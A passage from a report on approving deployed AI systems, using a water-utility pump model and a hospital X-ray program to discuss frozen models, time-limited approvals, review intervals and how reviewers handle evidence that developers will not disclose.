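The best-known example of approving a fixed version comes from aviation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The trade report *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply them to particular parts of aviation. In a separate paper on its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system works within its declared operating domain, and for configuration control (tracking which version is in use). In earlier concept papers, EASA appears to go further, expecting the maker to freeze a model at approval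 and leaving aside models that continue to learn in service.

Freezing the pump model prevents it from retraining itself every night, which would soon make the 90-day trial out of date and could lead the model to learn the wrong demand from a faulty flow meter.

But the town can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose 3,000 new homes raise peak demand by 18%, from 700 to 826 cubic metres an hour, which is more than the two pumps can deliver. The test results for version 3.2 are still an accurate record of how it performed, but the safety case no longer holds. Retraining the model would not be enough, because the utility also needs more pumping capacity.

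Aviation has a system for finding and correcting faults in service that many deployers of fixed models lack. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how airlines and manufacturers report incidents, investigators study them, and the American regulator orders corrections or, in extreme cases, grounds a fleet. They cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. If nobody is obliged to repair a frozen model, it can stay in use as the aircraft do, but with no assurance that its faults will be repaired.

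Planned updating is a compromise between freezing a system and letting it learn in use. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from a robotics company, ranks robots' autonomy from 0 to 5. It allows a robot to reach level 4 if it is frozen or changes only through controlled updates. A robot that learns on site can reach only level 3, and one that learns from a whole fleet can normally reach only level 2. On this view, the danger lies in changes that nobody checks before they take effect. The paper presents its thresholds as proposals, without data to support them, and outside reviewers have not yet assessed it.

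The pump utility could test an annual update on its stored summer days, run it alongside the old version with its output hidden, and then issue a new safety case. This works only if the developer supplies an update. Time-limited approval does not depend on the developer, because the utility can let its own permission lapse. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues suggest automatically revoking a profile after a set number of days unless someone renews it with new information. Eide and Holt would automatically suspend a robot's authorisation when it no longer meets its conditions.

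A deadline can stop a system that still works, or lead staff to sign off renewals without checking them. They would probably do this if a monthly renewal took three weeks of staff time. The utility can avoid these problems by setting each review interval according to how quickly the assumption could stop being true. If peak demand grows by 2% a year, it will take about three and a half years to rise from 700 to 750 cubic metres an hour, so a yearly check is ample. A float switch can jam overnight, which justifies a monthly test.

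Research offers little help in choosing these intervals. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that only 14 mainly addressed whether validation remains good over time. For now, deployers have to rely on engineering judgement and their own records.

The best arrangement for the pumps is to freeze the model between planned updates and let the approval expire. Without an expiry, the old safety case for the frozen model would have stayed in force after people moved into the new homes. Continuous retraining would have required a new safety case every morning.

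### When the developer will not disclose key evidence

Suppose the pump model's developer refuses to disclose its training data or any failures at other utilities. The reviewer should give the undisclosed evidence no weight, but should not assume it is bad, because a company can have good commercial reasons for secrecy. A statement from the developer that the data included droughts adds little if the developer of an unsound product would say the same.

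The reviewer can then remove the undisclosed evidence from the argument and see which claims are still supported. At the pump station, the limits on level and pressure are still supported, because they rest on the switches, the pump tests and the utility's own trials. If the utility had relied on the developer's statement about droughts to ask for a range of up to 14,000 cubic metres a day, the reviewer should reduce the upper limit to the 12,000 covered by the utility's replay.

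If the main claim fails, an independent assessor may be able to examine the evidence in confidence. At the highest of Hsu and colleagues' three levels of assurance, an outside assessor runs the tests and signs a report, and may work on site so that confidential material doesn't have to leave. The reviewer should check that the report covers the version on sale and lists what the assessor was not allowed to see.

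A deployer can sometimes gather the missing evidence itself. The hospital considering a program that signs off normal chest X-rays could run it silently while radiologists still read every image. In about four weeks, it would have 3,000 normal results to compare with the radiologists' readings. If none proved to be a miss, the program's true miss rate would plausibly be no higher than about 0.1%.

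How much evidence to demand also depends on how soon the organisation would discover a wrong approval and whether it could undo the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to ask about both explicitly. The utility would know within hours that the model was calling on the float switch too often, and could return to its timetable at once. The hospital might not learn of a missed tumour for a year. If the hospital can't get the developer's evidence, an assessor's report or enough results of its own, the reviewer should not allow the program to sign off images autonomously. The hospital could still use it to sort the reading queue, with a radiologist reading every image and a limit on how long any image can wait.
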